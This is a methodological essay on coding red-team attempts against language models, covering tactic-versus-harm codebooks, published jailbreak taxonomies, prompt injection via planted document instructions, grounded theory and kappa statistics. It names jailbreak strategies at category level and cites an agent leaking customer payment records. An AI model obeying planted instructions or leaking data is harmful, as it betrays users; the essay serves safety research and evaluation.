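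The harm is complete at the smallest level where a coder can see what the attacker wanted, what the system did and who would be harmed. In the six-turn example, that level is the conversation. The analyst would keep all six turns, code the conversation once as covert monitoring, and note that the code applies to turns 3 to 6. The summary of the exercise would then report the group's size as "60 of 2,000 conversations" instead of "60 cases".

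## Coding the method of attack apart from the harm sought

Coders who have agreed to treat each conversation as one attempt still need a way to label it. Picking the closest entry from a single list doesn't work if the list contains both "role play" and "self-harm", because "role play" describes how the red teamer asked and "self-harm" describes what could happen if the system answered. If the red teamer asks the model to play an unscrupulous doctor who recommends starvation diets, the attempt fits both labels, and two coders can choose differently even though both have read the transcript correctly.

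The totals are also hard to use. If coders file 300 attempts under "role play" and 120 under "self-harm", readers can't tell how often red teamers tried to elicit self-harm content, because an unknown number of the role-play attempts had the same aim.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it instead of the application's or user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 sets of attack categories and found that they mixed how attackers build an injection with other matters, such as the attacker's goal and the route by which the text arrives. These schemes, as *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) puts it, "answer different questions". Even the two most common terms are defined on different bases. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety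 training forbids, but a prompt injection by how it works. An attempt can be both, so coders must pick one if the list has a separate entry for each.

### Two codes for each attempt

The remedy is to record the tactic and the sought harm in separate fields. For the husband with the screenplay, the tactic is "fictional frame" and the sought harm is "covert monitoring". The list of tactics needs an entry for "direct request", because otherwise coders will leave the field blank when an attack uses no trick, and nobody will know whether they forgot to fill it in.

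Three optional fields are often worth including. The first records who would suffer the harm, which separates a man asking about his own phone from a man asking about his wife's. The second records whether the attempt succeeded. Because that is a judgement, the third describes what the system did, such as "gave general advice about phone settings, then refused", so that a later reader can judge the result again.

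Merging such fields loses information. WildGuard, a moderation benchmark from 2024, has separate labels for whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the model refused. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of a system that gave only a single verdict of safe or unsafe. Some of the mismatches came from answers that began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

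In the monitoring example, 35 of the 60 invented attempts are direct requests and 25 use a fictional frame. Suppose the coders have a mixed list with entries for "covert monitoring" and "fiction", and they choose "fiction" whenever they see a story.

| How the red teamer asked | Attempts | Code from a mixed list | Codes from two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 35 | Covert monitoring | Direct request; covert monitoring |
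| Through a story | 25 | Fiction | Fictional frame; covert monitoring |
| **Total for covert monitoring** | **60** | **35** | **60** |

The mixed list puts 25 of the 60 monitoring attempts (42%) under "fiction", among stories about bombs and drug laboratories. An analyst using that list would undercount the monitoring attempts and get a biased success rate. Suppose the assistant helped with 7 of the 35 direct requests and 15 of the 25 stories. The true success rate would be 22 of 60, or 37%, but the analyst would report 7 of 35, or 20%.

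Comparisons over time also become misleading. If the next exercise had 20 direct requests and 40 stories, the mixed count for covert monitoring would fall from 35 to 20, even though red teamers had sought the harm as often as before.

### A list of tactics from 28 interviews

A codebook with a separate field for tactics needs a list of them. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, built one by asking attackers what they did. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included security professionals, research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some demonstrated attacks during the interview.

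The researchers attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and then chose which categories would form the theory. Grounded theorists call these stages open, axial and selective coding. To build the list of tactics, the researchers went back to 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool". The final list has 35 techniques under 12 strategies, in five groups.

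| Group | What the attacker does | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form or language of the prompt | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing |
| Rhetoric | Persuades or misleads as one might a person | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting with other rules | Emulations; world building |
| Fictionalizing | Uses a genre, a plot or a character | Switching genres; re-storying; role play |
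| Stratagems | Exploits knowledge of how models work | Scattershot; meta-prompting |

This is a taxonomy of what attackers do, and almost nothing in it indicates which harm they seek. Socratic questioning is an exception, because attackers who use it refer indirectly to a group of people and play naive to expose the model's bias. A codebook with two lists would have "indirect reference" under tactics and "discrimination" under harms, because someone could refer just as indirectly to a weapon.

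One interviewee was already working with a spreadsheet that had ten or twenty adversarial approaches along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, so that the cells would show where the model was most likely to fail.

The researchers did not ask directly about harms, but interviewees brought them up. The table of those harms supports having a field for who is harmed, because it separates harms to the user from harms to others. It also separates outcomes the user wanted from outcomes they didn't, and suggestions of self-harm appear under both. One interviewee told a counselling model about some ordinary problems and it suggested suicide, so a coder would record a serious harm but no tactic.

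The sample consists of people who shared their attacks openly, so it probably missed methods others kept to themselves. Inie and colleagues also expected many of the techniques to go out of date, and noted that techniques often do so sooner than strategies. A codebook that has to last several exercises should therefore code tactics at a general level and leave the exact wording in the transcript. The five groups have lasted reasonably well, and 0DIN, which pays people for finding flaws in AI models, uses them too.

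### Separating a request from its disguise

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the same separation on a much larger scale. The researchers collected about 16,850 prompts from public chat logs in which users had tried to get harmful answers. They read about 200 by hand and defined 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 state each prompt's core request plainly and, as a separate task, list the prompt's tactics with an excerpt as evidence for each.

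GPT-4 listed 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers merged those with similar definitions, which left 5,688 groups. They used 13 risk categories for the plain harmful requests in their training dataset. The large number of tactics partly reflects how finely GPT-4 divided them, but it suggests that if an analyst let an algorithm add both tactics and harms to one list, variations in wording would far outnumber the harms.

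The average of six tactics per prompt also means that coders should be able to enter several for one attempt. *MAGIC* (2026) instead assigns each attack a primary tactic based on its dominant mechanism, although it can represent hybrids by joining codes. An earlier survey, also called *SoK* (2025), gives each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would conceal combinations. That rule is better for analysts looking for new hazards, because they gain little from knowing which tactic was dominant, and coders would spend time arguing about it.

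WildTeaming also tested what a model learns when its training data does not separate wording from harm. Its dataset contains harmful and harmless requests, each written both plainly and in the style of a jailbreak. A small Llama 2 model trained on all four kinds of prompt refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A version trained on only the harmful prompts refused 54.4% of them, apparently because it had learned to treat the style as the danger. A version trained on only the plainly worded prompts gave harmful answers to 57.5% of jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on the full dataset. These models are old and small, but a person who learns the categories from a list that mixes methods with harms could easily confuse the two in the same way.

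Separate fields also let an evaluator report results for each kind of wording. *WildGuard* (2024) reports scores out of 100 for classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Llama Guard scored 56.0 overall, but 70.5 on plain prompts and 32.6 on adversarial ones. Builders of automated attackers also separate method from harm. *AutoPI* (2026) cites systems that look for an attack for every pairing of risk category and attack style. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues draw on separate pools of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics.

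### Outcomes and factors when an agent acts

An agent can cause harm while carrying out an innocent request, so there may be no deceptive prompt to code. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, looked for such cases by giving agents ordinary tasks in 30 simulated services, including email, payments and messaging. In one case, the user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent posts the customer's address and payment records in a messaging channel shared with an outside collections company.

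Their taxonomy has ten harmful outcomes, such as leaks of sensitive information, economic harm and physical harm. A separate list has twelve factors that can lead to them, including poisoned memory, infrastructure failure and failed human oversight. Prompt injection and jailbreaks together count as one factor. The researchers label the outcome from what the agent observably did, and the factor from the interaction that initiated the harm. A scenario can have several outcomes but only one factor.

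A factor is broader than a tactic because it can be something like an infrastructure failure, which requires no action by a red teamer. Factors are easier to identify here than in ordinary logs, because the automated red teamer chose one when it wrote each scenario. Outcomes were harder to label. Two judge models agreed that 192 of the 1,000 scenarios ended in harm, but for 11 of those they chose no harm category in common. Some outcomes overlap. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong record causes data loss and also takes an unauthorized action.

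When red teamers attack an agent, coders should record the outcome separately from the harm sought. If a red teamer tries to make an agent forward a woman's email and the agent deletes her mailbox instead, the harm sought is covert monitoring and the outcome is data loss. A coder with only one harm field would have to leave one of these out.

### Attempts that are hard to code

Instructions planted in a document are hard to code because the method seems to be the danger. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary and the agent sends the report, the attack has succeeded. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command. A coder therefore needs the planted text, the user's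 task and the system's rules about which sources to trust.

The two codes still work in most such cases. "Planted instruction" is the tactic, and the sought harm is whatever would happen if the agent obeyed, such as a leak of a confidential report. The sought harm is harder to code when obeying would do almost nothing, for example when the text tells the agent to answer with a single word. A stranger would still have taken control of the agent, so coders can enter "loss of the user's control" as the sought harm and leave open whether it deserves its own category. They should code the sought harm from the design of the attack, as Chang and colleagues do, and record what happened separately, because an agent may obey on one run and not on the next.

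Some red teamers have no particular harm in mind. One told Inie and colleagues in an interview, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Coders can record the tactic of such an attempt and enter "no identifiable harm". That code must be separate from "Other", which should mark attempts that seek a harm no category covers, so that analysts can find new hazards. *MAGIC* combines several meanings in its last tactic code, "none of these", which covers rewritten prompts that failed, prompts that drifted from their original aim, and prompts that fit no known pattern. An analyst looking for new tactics would have to reread every prompt with that code to find the ones that fit no known pattern.

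A red teamer's stated aim can also differ from the request. One might write "testing privacy settings" and then ask how to get into his sister's email. Coders should base the code for the harm sought on the request, use the stated aim to settle ambiguities, and note the mismatch. The red teamer's motive doesn't affect this code. Some interviewees made a game of getting a methamphetamine recipe, but a working recipe is just as dangerous when someone gets it for fun.

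Disguising a request makes it harder to interpret. Testers of DALL-E 2, for example, used "visual synonyms", innocent words for pictures that resemble forbidden ones. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares fresh human judgements with the labels in an existing dataset of prompts. People changed the label from safe to harmful in 18.7% of adversarial cases and 7.0% of plain ones. Writing out the plain request before choosing a harm code, as GPT-4 did for WildTeaming, is a sensible precaution.

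But a coder can also strip away too much of the fictional framing. A novelist who wants a scene in which a husband reads his wife's messages may not be asking how to do it. One workable test is whether the requested answer would be useful outside the story. If it wouldn't, the attempt has a fictional frame and no identifiable harm.

### The case for a single list

A single list is easier for coders, who make one decision per attempt and have less to learn, and it is enough for some collections. In the HackAPrompt competition, according to Inie and colleagues, entrants nearly always had to make the model print the same sentence, so a field for the sought harm would have added nothing. Similarly, a set of requests that use no tricks doesn't need a field for tactics.

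For a varied set, using one code instead of two probably saves little time, because coders spend most of their time reading the transcript, which they have to do either way. If the second code took 15 seconds, it would add a little over eight hours for 2,000 attempts. To find the 25 lost monitoring attempts later, an analyst would have to suspect that they were there and reread everything under "fiction".

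The claim about training is weaker still. Coders have to learn 32 definitions, for 12 tactics and 20 harms, whether the entries are in one list or two. With one list, they also need a rule for attempts that fit two entries. A rule of always recording the harm would keep the harm on record for the 25 attempts, but coders would then record a tactic only when they could find no harm, which would make the tactic counts useless.

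Using two lists produces two sets of totals, which can confuse readers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks once by how researchers study them and again by target and technique, and uses a footnote to explain why the counts differ. A heading that states which field a table counts would usually prevent the confusion.

The more serious risk is that analysts keep adding fields. Chang and colleagues describe injections along nine dimensions with two values each, which gives 512 combinations. With 2,000 attempts, each combination would average about four. They admit a dimension only if no other can fully express the distinction and changing its value would affect which defences work. A red-team codebook can use a similar test and add a field only if the answer could change what the developer does. In the monitoring example, a field for who would be harmed passes, because the developer may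 want one rule for a father checking a six-year-old's tablet and another for a husband reading his wife's messages.

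## Choosing the starting categories and writing the codebook

In a codebook that lists tactics and harms separately, the techniques that Inie and colleagues collected from attackers can fill much of the tactics list, but the harms list has no equally obvious source. Analysts can take harm categories from a law or a published taxonomy, build them from the attack attempts themselves, or start with a published list and add to it when coders find something it doesn't cover.

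### Starting from a predefined list

One of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed fixed 22 categories before the red teaming began. This participant was studying whether models meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and also ran sessions in Spanish and Basque. A fixed list suits that kind of work because using the same categories in both languages makes the results comparable, and if a regulator asks about bias, the team can show its results for that category.

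Laws differ between countries, though. Another interviewee, working abroad, found it hard to say whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from that at home. Analysts who base a list on law should record which country's law they used.

A list can also start from moral theory. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sort 66 types of harm into eleven categories and compare the categories with eleven ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They wanted categories that don't overlap, so for each one they asked whether removing it would leave harms that the others couldn't express, and found that it would in every case.

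But the test shows only that the taxonomy needs each category, and an attempt may still fit several. Careful coders could disagree about whether to put a case of a man tracking his wife's phone under "Surveillance and Privacy" (a technological harm in the taxonomy), "Loss of social privacy" (a harm to reputation or identity), or "Loss of Individual Control, Agency, and Choice".

Teams that reuse a dataset usually take their starting categories from it. One interviewee worked with the 14 harm categories of the BeaverTails dataset, and another took a definition of toxicity from the paper behind a classifier. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that such challenges to existing labels were rare.

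Even a carefully made list can have gaps. Experts read about 500 trajectories for each of three agent benchmarks and drew up a list of failures that included "invalid action" and "impossible action". When Lu and colleagues ran an automated form of grounded theory on the same trajectories, they found agents that did nothing when they needed to act. Neither category covers this failure, because both apply only when the agent attempts an action. Although the experts built their list from data, anyone who reuses it is starting with predefined categories.

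### Building categories from the attempts

One interviewee collected conversations in which people had tried to break a chatbot, then grouped them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues contrast this with the 22 categories fixed in advance. In their view, predefined categories keep an exercise in line with its goals but may leave out unexpected harms. Categories drawn from the data can include those harms, but they are more subjective and less consistent because the researcher decides what belongs where.

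This contrast comes from two people with different projects, and it hasn't been tested by coding the same conversations both ways. It is still reasonable, since another researcher might well have found four or nine types of risk in the same conversations. But predefined lists are subjective too. One interviewee, who built a dataset about stigmas, asked people for suggestions and reviewed papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. The advantage of a predefined list is that others can read it and object before the red teaming starts.

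More seriously, a bottom-up analysis can find only the hazards that the exercise elicited. The instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026 varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length and how narrowly they named a risk. In the simulated attacks, the instructions named physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy. Changing the named harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model.

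This is why they call risk coverage a design decision. An exercise may turn up little harm of some kind because of its instructions, and it "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The two ratios come from language models attacking other language models, so they may not hold for human red teamers, but the point about absence doesn't depend on the ratios.

In the monitoring example, if the instructions had told all 100 people to act as criminals attacking a company, few would have asked about girlfriends or daughters. The analysts would probably have found no reason to create a category for covert monitoring, however carefully they read the transcripts.

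### A fixed list with a monitored "Other"

The two approaches can be combined, as Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) did in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* for 3,211 discussions in which groups of AI agents had reached a wrong answer. They fixed six broad categories in advance, such as reasoning failures and failures to recover from a mistake. A language model then summarised what had gone wrong in each discussion and proposed three to eight short tags with evidence. Software matched the tags to the six categories but left a tag unmatched if the fit was weak.

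They treated the unmatched tags as signs of gaps in the list. They clustered these tags, then used another model to assign each cluster to an existing label, mark it as needing a new one, or leave it unmatched. They repeated the process and split any label that had grown too large.

To check the taxonomy, three annotators described the failures in 200 discussions in their own words before seeing it. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted a narrower label. This is a more demanding check than asking people to choose from the list, because people given a list will usually find something on it that seems to fit. A red-team analyst can copy the procedure, but the percentages don't show how complete a list of harms would be, since nobody was attacking these agents.

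One of their quality measures, the share of labels that covered at least 5% of the data, shouldn't be copied. Covert monitoring made up 3% of the invented set, so including a label for it would have counted against a taxonomy.

The simplest mixed scheme for a red-team codebook is a published list of harms plus "Other". Coders who choose "Other" must write a sentence explaining why, as NVIDIA's annotators did, and somebody must read those sentences regularly. In the monitoring example, that reader would see explanations for 36 of the 60 attempts and would probably notice that they were similar.

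The remaining 24 would still be under "Privacy" and "Harassment", because coders send an attempt to "Other" only when they think no named category fits. Analysts therefore need to sample the named categories as well. If they reread one attempt in ten, they could expect to find two or three of the 24. That is too few to estimate the group's size, but it could be enough to make them read both categories in full.

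The drawback of a mixed scheme is upkeep. When analysts add a category, they have to rewrite the definitions next to it, teach it to the coders and recode earlier attempts. They also can't compare results with last year's exercise unless they keep the old code in a separate field. With both codes, they can report that "Other" has 240 attempts under the old list and 204 under the new one.

This work is worthwhile for most exercises. A fixed list is enough when the only aim is to repeat a test and compare the results. Building every category from the data makes most sense for a new kind of system, because existing lists will probably fit it badly.

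### Grounded theory, step by step

Analysts can build categories from data using grounded theory, a method that sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). They wanted researchers to develop theories from what they observed, at a time when much of sociology was testing existing theories. Strauss and Juliet Corbin later described three stages, called open, axial and selective coding, in *Basics of Qualitative Research* (1990).

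**Open coding** means reading the material closely and attaching short descriptive labels rather than choosing from a fixed list. An analyst working on the monitoring example might write "tracking girlfriend's phone", "reading daughter's email" and "hiding app from wife". The labels will be untidy and overlap, which is normal at this stage.

Inie and colleagues did their open coding in four rounds. Two of them coded three interviews together, then invited one of the interviewees to join because they valued his knowledge. The three coders divided the next ten interviews between them, coded two more together, and wrote descriptions of many of the tags. One researcher then coded the remaining 13 alone. Coding together gave them a chance to notice when they were using the same tag differently.

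Analysts use **constant comparison** throughout the process, comparing each new passage with earlier passages under the same code and comparing the codes with each other. For example, they compare the father's request about the six-year-old's tablet with the request about the girlfriend's phone. Both people want to watch somebody without that person knowing, but only the father is responsible for the person he wants to watch. That difference may justify two codes.

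After each comparison, Lu and colleagues add a category to the codebook, merge it with another, split it or flag it for later. They merge whenever a compatible category exists, which keeps the codebook short. But an analyst looking for new hazards should be slower to merge, because a hazard such as covert monitoring is close enough to "Privacy" to be absorbed into it.

**Memos** are notes that analysts write to themselves about why they made a choice or what puzzles them. One might read, "Could be privacy, but he isn't after any particular fact. He wants to know where she is all the time. Is the daughter's email the same?" Without the memo, analysts who are later asked why the codebook has two categories would have to rely on memory, and they may not remember.

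**Axial coding** groups the codes and connects them, for example by cause, condition or consequence. Access to the other person's phone is a condition of many monitoring requests. Installing an app and hiding it are actions, and a consequence is that a woman loses control of her private messages. Because of these connections, "hiding app from wife" belongs with "tracking girlfriend's phone", although the requests may share few words.

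Some codes won't fit into any group. Inie and colleagues had some uncategorised tags left over, including "privacy", "persuasion" and "toys". Glaser came to object to axial coding because he thought looking for causes and conditions forces the data into a ready-made frame. A red-team analyst can take his objection as a reason to leave some codes unconnected.

**Selective coding** means choosing one core category and relating the others to it. For Inie and colleagues, the core was the activity itself, which they hadn't called red teaming when they began. Someone building a taxonomy needs a set of categories more than a single theory, so they can often skip this stage. It may still help to ask what the attempts in a group have in common. The monitoring attempts, for example, may all work only if the person being monitored doesn't find out.

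Grounded theorists also let the analysis guide what they collect next. After their first interview, Inie and colleagues prioritized asking people to demonstrate an attack. An analyst who has received 2,000 finished transcripts can't ask the red teamers for anything new, but can choose which transcripts to read next. For example, an analyst who finds several monitoring requests under "Other" would be sensible to look for more under "Harassment".

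The work stops at **saturation**, when new data no longer add categories or change the existing ones. Inie and colleagues judged that they had reached it after 28 interviews. Lu and colleagues stop when the number of new categories stays below a threshold for two rounds in a row.

Saturation works well for common hazards but can miss rare ones. Suppose an analyst reads the 2,000 invented attempts in random batches of 100 and stops after 400 because the last two batches added nothing new. The 400 would contain about 12 of the 60 monitoring attempts. But a hazard that red teamers sought in only four of the 2,000 attempts would have about a 41% chance (roughly 0.8⁴) of not appearing in the 400.

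### A taxonomy built by hand

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied grounded theory to systems in which several AI agents work together. Their taxonomy, MAST, classifies task failures, not attacks. They count a system as failing if it doesn't do what the user asked, such as write a working program.

To produce a draft, six experts read more than 150 trajectories. They used open coding, compared new failures with earlier ones, wrote memos, and stopped when further trajectories showed no new kinds of failure.

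Three annotators then tested the draft in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled the same five trajectories. Between rounds they discussed their disagreements and reworded, split, merged, added or removed entries, and by the end they agreed closely. The final version has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. The modes include repeating steps, losing the conversation history and ignoring another agent's input.

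The revision rounds are most worth copying, because a definition that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. But the three rounds used only five trajectories each, 15 in total, so some of the rarer failure modes may hardly have been tested. The annotated dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 trajectories, according to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*.

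MAST also does not develop a full grounded theory. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) sorts studies by how much interpretation they offer, and places MAST among those that organise data into themes without explaining what underlies them. This matters little for a codebook, because coders don't need a theory of a failure to recognise it.

Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the 14 modes are complete, and later work shows how much they depend on the systems in the sample. Even with a careful method, the six experts could find only failures that those systems could produce. The agents in each system shared a workspace and were directed by a program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private from one another. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, including one in which the team never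 discovers that a member has a capability it needs. Conversely, the MAST mode of losing a shared conversation history can't occur among agents that never had one.

### Thematic analysis and content analysis

Instead of grounded theory, red-team papers often use one of two closely related methods. The first is content analysis, which assigns texts to categories by explicit rules, usually to count them. Different coders should reach the same result, so researchers measure their agreement and treat disagreement as error. The standard handbook is Klaus Krippendorff's *Content Analysis*.

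Thematic analysis looks for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described it in *Using Thematic Analysis in Psychology* (2006). In the "reflexive" form they now favour, a theme is the researcher's interpretation, so two researchers who see different themes in the same interviews haven't necessarily made a mistake. Thematic analysis doesn't require researchers to produce a theory or to collect new data in response to the analysis.

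Feffer and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis to find their thirteen dimensions. Three of them read overlapping sets of instructions and treated disagreements as something to discuss. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also used thematic analysis, but with more emphasis on consistency. Two researchers coded the first few interviews separately, merged their codebooks and used the merged version for the rest. They settled unclear cases by consensus and finished with 47 codes under 21 broader ones.

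Red-team analysts need both attitudes, at different times. While they are looking for new hazards, a disagreement between coders can be useful because it may show that one category covers two things. Once they report that 60 of 2,000 attempts sought covert monitoring, they are doing content analysis, and the figure means little unless another coder using the same codebook would also count about 60.

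### Writing a codebook entry

For another coder to arrive at the same figure, the entry needs more than a name and a definition. It should say what to include and exclude, describe a clear case and a borderline case, and name the nearest rival, which is the category that coders are most likely to choose by mistake. An entry for covert monitoring could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Covert monitoring |
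| Definition | The red teamer seeks a way to follow the location, messages or activities of a relative or a current or former partner without that person's knowledge. |
| Include | Tracking a phone; reading messages or email; using a hidden camera; hiding the signs of any of these; requests inside a story, if the method would work outside it |
| Exclude | Location sharing that both people freely agreed to; help with finding or removing a tracker |
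| Clear case | A man asks how to track his girlfriend's phone without her knowing. |
| Borderline case | A father asks how to check a six-year-old's tablet without telling the child. Use this code, enter "young child" as the person harmed, and flag the attempt for review. |
| Nearest rival | "Privacy", then "Harassment" |

The category's name describes the harm, not the tool. A coder might not apply "spyware" to a case where a man picks up his wife's unlocked phone, and "stalking" would include cases that belong under "Harassment".

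A category's exclusions deserve as much care as its definition. A woman who fears that her husband is tracking her may use almost the same words as a husband who wants to track his wife. If coders put both requests in one category and a developer then trains a model to refuse that category, the model may refuse to help the woman.

The entry gives coders an instruction for the father but leaves open whether he belongs in the category permanently. Analysts can easily remove flagged attempts later, but they would struggle to find attempts that coders had scattered among other categories.

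The boundary with "Privacy" depends on what the red teamer would get from the answer. If the answer itself would reveal personal information, such as a home address, the code is "Privacy". If it would give the red teamer a way to keep watching someone, the code is "Covert monitoring". The boundary with "Harassment" depends on whether the red teamer wants the other person to notice. Threats and insults have their effect only if the target receives them, while covert monitoring fails if the target finds out. Applied to four invented requests, the rules give these codes:

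| Request | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find an ex-wife's new address | Privacy | The answer would reveal the information. |
| Read a wife's messages without her noticing | Covert monitoring | The answer would give him a way to watch her. |
| Write forty insulting messages to an ex-wife | Harassment | He wants her to read them. |
| Track an ex-wife's phone in order to turn up wherever she goes | Covert monitoring | He asks for a way to watch her; the coder notes the planned harassment. |

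The last request could reasonably go under "Harassment", and another team might prefer that. It matters more that the codebook specifies one category, because otherwise each coder will choose alone. If the man goes on to ask for help writing threats, coders record a second attempt under "Harassment".

Analysts often discover such boundaries only after they have started coding. Feffer and colleagues found that their code for definitions of harm overlapped with their codes for worked examples and for evaluation criteria. Two of them rechecked the instructions and recorded whether each one defined harm explicitly, explained it briefly or did neither. A note in the first codebook distinguishing the code from the most similar one might have saved them some of that work.

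Adding an entry also means revising related ones. "Privacy" and "Harassment" now each need an exclusion that sends coders to "Covert monitoring". Otherwise, a coder who starts at "Privacy" may decide its definition fits well enough and read no further.

Before using the entry, the team should show it to someone who knows the subject. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend defining risks with domain experts, but none of their 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. For covert monitoring, the expert might be someone who supports victims of domestic abuse. That person could point out that some abusers openly make their partners share their location, so the partners know about the monitoring but can't refuse it. The word "freely" in the exclusions stops coders from treating this as innocent, but the definition doesn't cover it because the monitoring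 isn't secret. The team would have to widen the definition or add coerced monitoring to the entry for "Harassment".

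## Measuring and using disagreement between coders

Two careful coders with the same codebook might find 60 and 45 covert monitoring attempts in the invented set of 2,000. To see how much a count depends on the coder, analysts have two or more people code the same attempts independently, then compare the labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of attempts that both coders labeled the same way. But coders who picked labels at random would sometimes agree, and would agree nearly always if one label was very common, so kappa statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance.

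### How Fleiss' kappa works

The statistician Joseph Fleiss published his version of kappa in 1971. It works for any fixed number of coders, as long as each coder gives each attempt exactly one label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of coder pairs that chose the same label for an attempt, averaged over all attempts. If two of three coders choose "Privacy" and the third chooses "Harassment", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the attempt scores 1/3.

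Chance agreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole exercise would match. If 50% of all labels are "Privacy", 30% are "Harassment" and 20% are "Covert monitoring", chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38.

The denominator, here 0.62, is the most by which coders could beat chance. If their observed agreement is 0.69, they beat chance by 0.31, and kappa is 0.31 ÷ 0.62, or 0.5. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement.

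A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the coders agreed less often than they would by chance. Ganguli and colleagues give the lower limit as minus infinity, which appears to be a mistake. For two coders, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) gives the limit as −(chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), which is the value of kappa when the coders never agree.

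With more coders, total disagreement may be impossible. If four coders split two against two on every attempt, two of the six pairs still agree. Observed agreement is then 0.33, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is −0.33. Fleiss' kappa can't fall below −1 ÷ (number of coders − 1). The slip doesn't affect Anthropic's results, but a reader who believed that minus infinity meant "no agreement" could think a kappa of 0 was a respectable score.

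### The agreement figures from 2022

In Anthropic's sample of 1,000 attacks, three reviewers rated the success of each attack on the 0-to-4 scale the red teamers had used. Kappa among all four raters, the red teamer and the three reviewers, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and lower ratings as failure. It was highest, at 0.55, among the reviewers alone with the same two categories.

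Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement". On a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, 0.49 and 0.55 are "moderate", but Landis and Koch based their labels on personal opinion.

The first figure is probably low partly because of the measure used. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of ratings, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) points out, so a 3 and a 4 count as complete disagreement, just as a 0 and a 4 do. Merging the ratings into two groups removes many of these small disagreements.

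All three figures concern whether an attack succeeded. The paper reports no agreement figure for its 20 topic tags, so it doesn't show whether reviewers could agree on which harm the attacker sought. The datasheet mentions up to six tags per transcript, which would fit three reviewers choosing up to two each. But it lists no field for which reviewer chose which tag, so later users can't easily calculate agreement themselves.

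Cemri and colleagues measured agreement on categories when they built MAST, their taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and reported a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but the annotators had already revised the definitions together. A harder test would be to give the codebook to coders who had not helped write it.

### Why rare hazards get low kappas

Suppose two coders go through the 2,000 invented attempts and each applies the code "Covert monitoring" to 60 of them, or 3%. They disagree on 80 attempts. The table compares this code with one that each coder applies to half of the attempts.

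| | Code used for 3% | Code used for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 20 | 960 |
| Only one coder applies it | 80 | 80 |
| Neither applies it | 1,900 | 960 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 94.2% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **0.31** | **0.92** |

The coders disagree equally often in both columns. But two people who each applied the rare code to a random 3% of attempts would agree on 94.2% of all attempts, mostly because neither applied it, so raw agreement of 96% is only slightly better than chance.

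*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) shows the effect with medical data. Two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 ratings were "yes". When the researchers changed the data so that 27 of the matching ratings were "yes" and 26 were "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

The 0.31 reflects real disagreement about where the category ends. At least one coder applied the rare code to 100 attempts, but both applied it to only 20 of them. This is a reason to read the 80 disputed attempts and revise the definition. It isn't evidence that covert monitoring is an imaginary hazard.

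A fixed pass mark for kappa is a bad way to choose hazard categories. To reach 0.8, the coders could disagree on about 200 attempts for the common code but only 23 for the rare one. New hazards are usually rare in the data, so a fixed pass mark would tend to exclude them.

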